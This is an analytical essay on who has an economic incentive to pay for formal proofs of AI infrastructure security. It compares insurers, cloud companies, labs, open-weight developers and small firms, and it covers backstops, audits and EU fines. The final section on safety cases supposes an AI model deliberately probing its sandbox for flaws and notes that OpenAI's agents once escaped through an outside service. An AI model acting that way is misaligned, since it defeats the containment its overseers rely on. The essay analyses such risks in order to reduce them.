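LawAI explains why insurers might pay for precautions that their customers wouldn't. A homeowner who makes a house fire-resistant also protects the neighbours, but gains nothing from protecting them. An insurer that covers the whole neighbourhood gains from every house that doesn't burn. The same reasoning applies to shared software. Suppose 500 firms use one sandbox, and a $2 million-a-year proof would cut each firm's expected claims by $10,000 a year. No firm would buy the proof alone, but an insurer that covered more than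 200 of them would save more on claims than the proof cost.

The risk is hard to insure because a flaw in the shared sandbox could hit all 500 firms at once, and the insurer couldn't use some firms' premiums to pay other firms' claims. An insurer would also need to know how often such failures happen, which is why CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* proposes a federal database of AI incidents.

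### Four kinds of developer

OpenAI and Anthropic earn almost all their revenue from their models. Other developers would face different losses from a breach and have different degrees of control over the software their customers use.

| Developer | Who bears the loss | Who controls the running software | Who can spread a proof's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies that also build models, such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon | the company, its customers and outsiders | the company | the company, over all its cloud customers |
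| Specialist laboratories, such as OpenAI and Anthropic | the laboratory, its customers and outsiders | the laboratory, or a cloud partner for sales made there | the laboratory for access rules, the cloud company for isolation |
| Developers who release weights for others to run | mostly whoever runs the model, and outsiders | whoever runs the model | whoever maintains the shared serving software |
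| Small firms building on others' models | the firm until its money runs out, then its customers | the firm for tools and permissions, its supplier for the rest | the supplier |

Cloud companies have the best reason to formally verify the code that isolates customers from one another, and less reason to worry about any single model. A customer who loses trust in one model can often switch to another on the same cloud, so the cloud company keeps most of the business. If the isolation failed, the customer would have a reason to move everything to another cloud.

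A specialist laboratory has no other business to fall back on, so a loss of trust in its models would hurt it more. But it rents much of its computing, and its cloud provider is better placed to pay for proofs that the machines are isolated. That leaves the laboratory to verify the smaller components: the rules on agents' actions, access to weights and the sandbox's settings.

Proofs may also save a laboratory money on code review. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September. If 200 engineers, rather than the ten in the earlier example, each spent a day a week reviewing such changes, the review would cost $10 million a year. Replacing a quarter of it with proofs would save $2.5 million a year, which covers the example proof even if no breach happens.

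A developer that releases a model's weights has no secret weights to protect, so a proof about who can read them is worthless. It can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded, and anyone who runs the model can remove the checks around it. Its customers lose less from a breach of its servers, and it loses little when somebody else's sandbox fails. The software that many people use to run such models could still justify a proof, but its maintainers may have many users and little income, as OpenSSL's once did. If the developer also sells access to the model on its own servers, that part of its business is like a specialist laboratory's.

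A small firm can lose only what it has, so its owners bear only part of a large loss. Suppose a firm with $5 million in assets runs an agent that could cause $50 million of damage. A proof that cut the yearly probability of that damage by half a percentage point would prevent $250,000 of expected damage a year but save the owners only $25,000. The firm should buy verified components if its supplier offers them, and spend its own effort on checking the permissions it gives its agents.

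### Harms no company could pay for

A large company's shareholders also can't lose more than the company is worth, but that is a much larger sum. Anthropic was aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion in November. If one of its models caused $10 trillion of damage, shareholders would lose at most 14% of that. Cutting the yearly probability of such a disaster by one in 10,000 would still be worth up to $140 million a year to them, compared with $500 for the small firm above. So a very valuable company can still have a motive to prevent harm that exceeds its own value, provided its managers believe that the risk is real and that a proof would reduce it.

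A breach is less likely to threaten a developer's revenue when the harm is spread thinly over many people. Suppose criminals use a stolen model for fraud, and 100 million people each lose $20. The total is $2 billion, but few victims could trace their loss to the developer, and fewer would sue over $20. Many wouldn't be its customers, so they couldn't take their business elsewhere. The developer could therefore lose almost no revenue. Criminals might also commit the fraud with a rival's model, and the developer can't prevent that by paying for proofs about its own software.

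Anthropic's legal form gives its directors some room to count such losses. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance its stockholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct materially affects and with a stated public purpose, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The legal form sets no weights for that balance, and under Delaware law only stockholders can sue to enforce it. Mowshowitz reads the filing as showing that Anthropic won't slow its development unless the rest of the industry does too. A proof costs far less than slowing down, so the legal form might still influence whether Anthropic funds one.

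Governments could supply some of the motive for verification that revenue doesn't. CSIS proposes that Congress prepare a federal backstop for catastrophic AI losses that private insurers can't absorb, modeled on the Price-Anderson Act, which combines insurance and limited liability for nuclear accidents. A backstop would mean more victims got paid, but it could weaken the developer's motive by moving part of the loss to taxpayers. CSIS also wants governments to license independent verification organizations. If a government limited the backstop to developers these organizations had approved, it could restore some of the motive, and a proof might count towards approval.

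AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* proposes a cheaper step, modelled on a US terrorism-insurance programme. The programme gives insurers detailed scenarios, such as a radioactive car bomb in Atlanta, and asks them to estimate the total losses. The same exercise for AI would produce loss estimates for specific failures, but someone would still have to estimate how likely each failure is.

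### Rules that might reward a proof

In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord that calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, September 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*). Nobody can enforce it in court. A developer could give its auditor a proof that only approved programs can read the weights, and the auditor could re-run it. But an auditor may be satisfied with a written policy and a sample of access records, which cost much less. Under any audit requirement, including Illinois's audit law, a proof saves money only if the auditor accepts it in place of other work.

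The EU has stronger means of enforcement. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity. The maximum fine is 3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025, so the maximum in 2026 is about $138 million. Its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33 billion, so the maximum in 2027 will be about $1 billion or more. That exceeds the $400 million at which the example proof breaks even, although regulators rarely impose the maximum. The Act doesn't require proofs, and a regulator could find ordinary security measures adequate.

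Safety cases might give proofs a clearer role. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The railway and nuclear industries already use them, and AI developers have proposed them for their models. How much a proof adds depends on how the argument is structured.

Suppose a developer puts the chance that its model tries to do serious harm at 10%, and the chance that its sandbox would fail to contain such an attempt at 2%. A proof cuts the chance of a sandbox failure to 0.5%. If harm requires both failures, and they are independent, the risk falls from

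> 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.2% to 0.10 × 0.005 = 0.05%,

so the proof removes three-quarters of it. If either failure alone is enough to cause harm, the risk falls only from about 12% to about 10.5%. That would be the case if the model had legitimate access to the internet, and outsiders could also exploit the sandbox.

The assumption of independence is doubtful because a model that is trying to cause harm may search for flaws in its sandbox. The 2% therefore has to apply to a sandbox under deliberate attack. A proof suits that requirement better than testing does, but it covers only the sandbox, and OpenAI's agents escaped through a service outside it.
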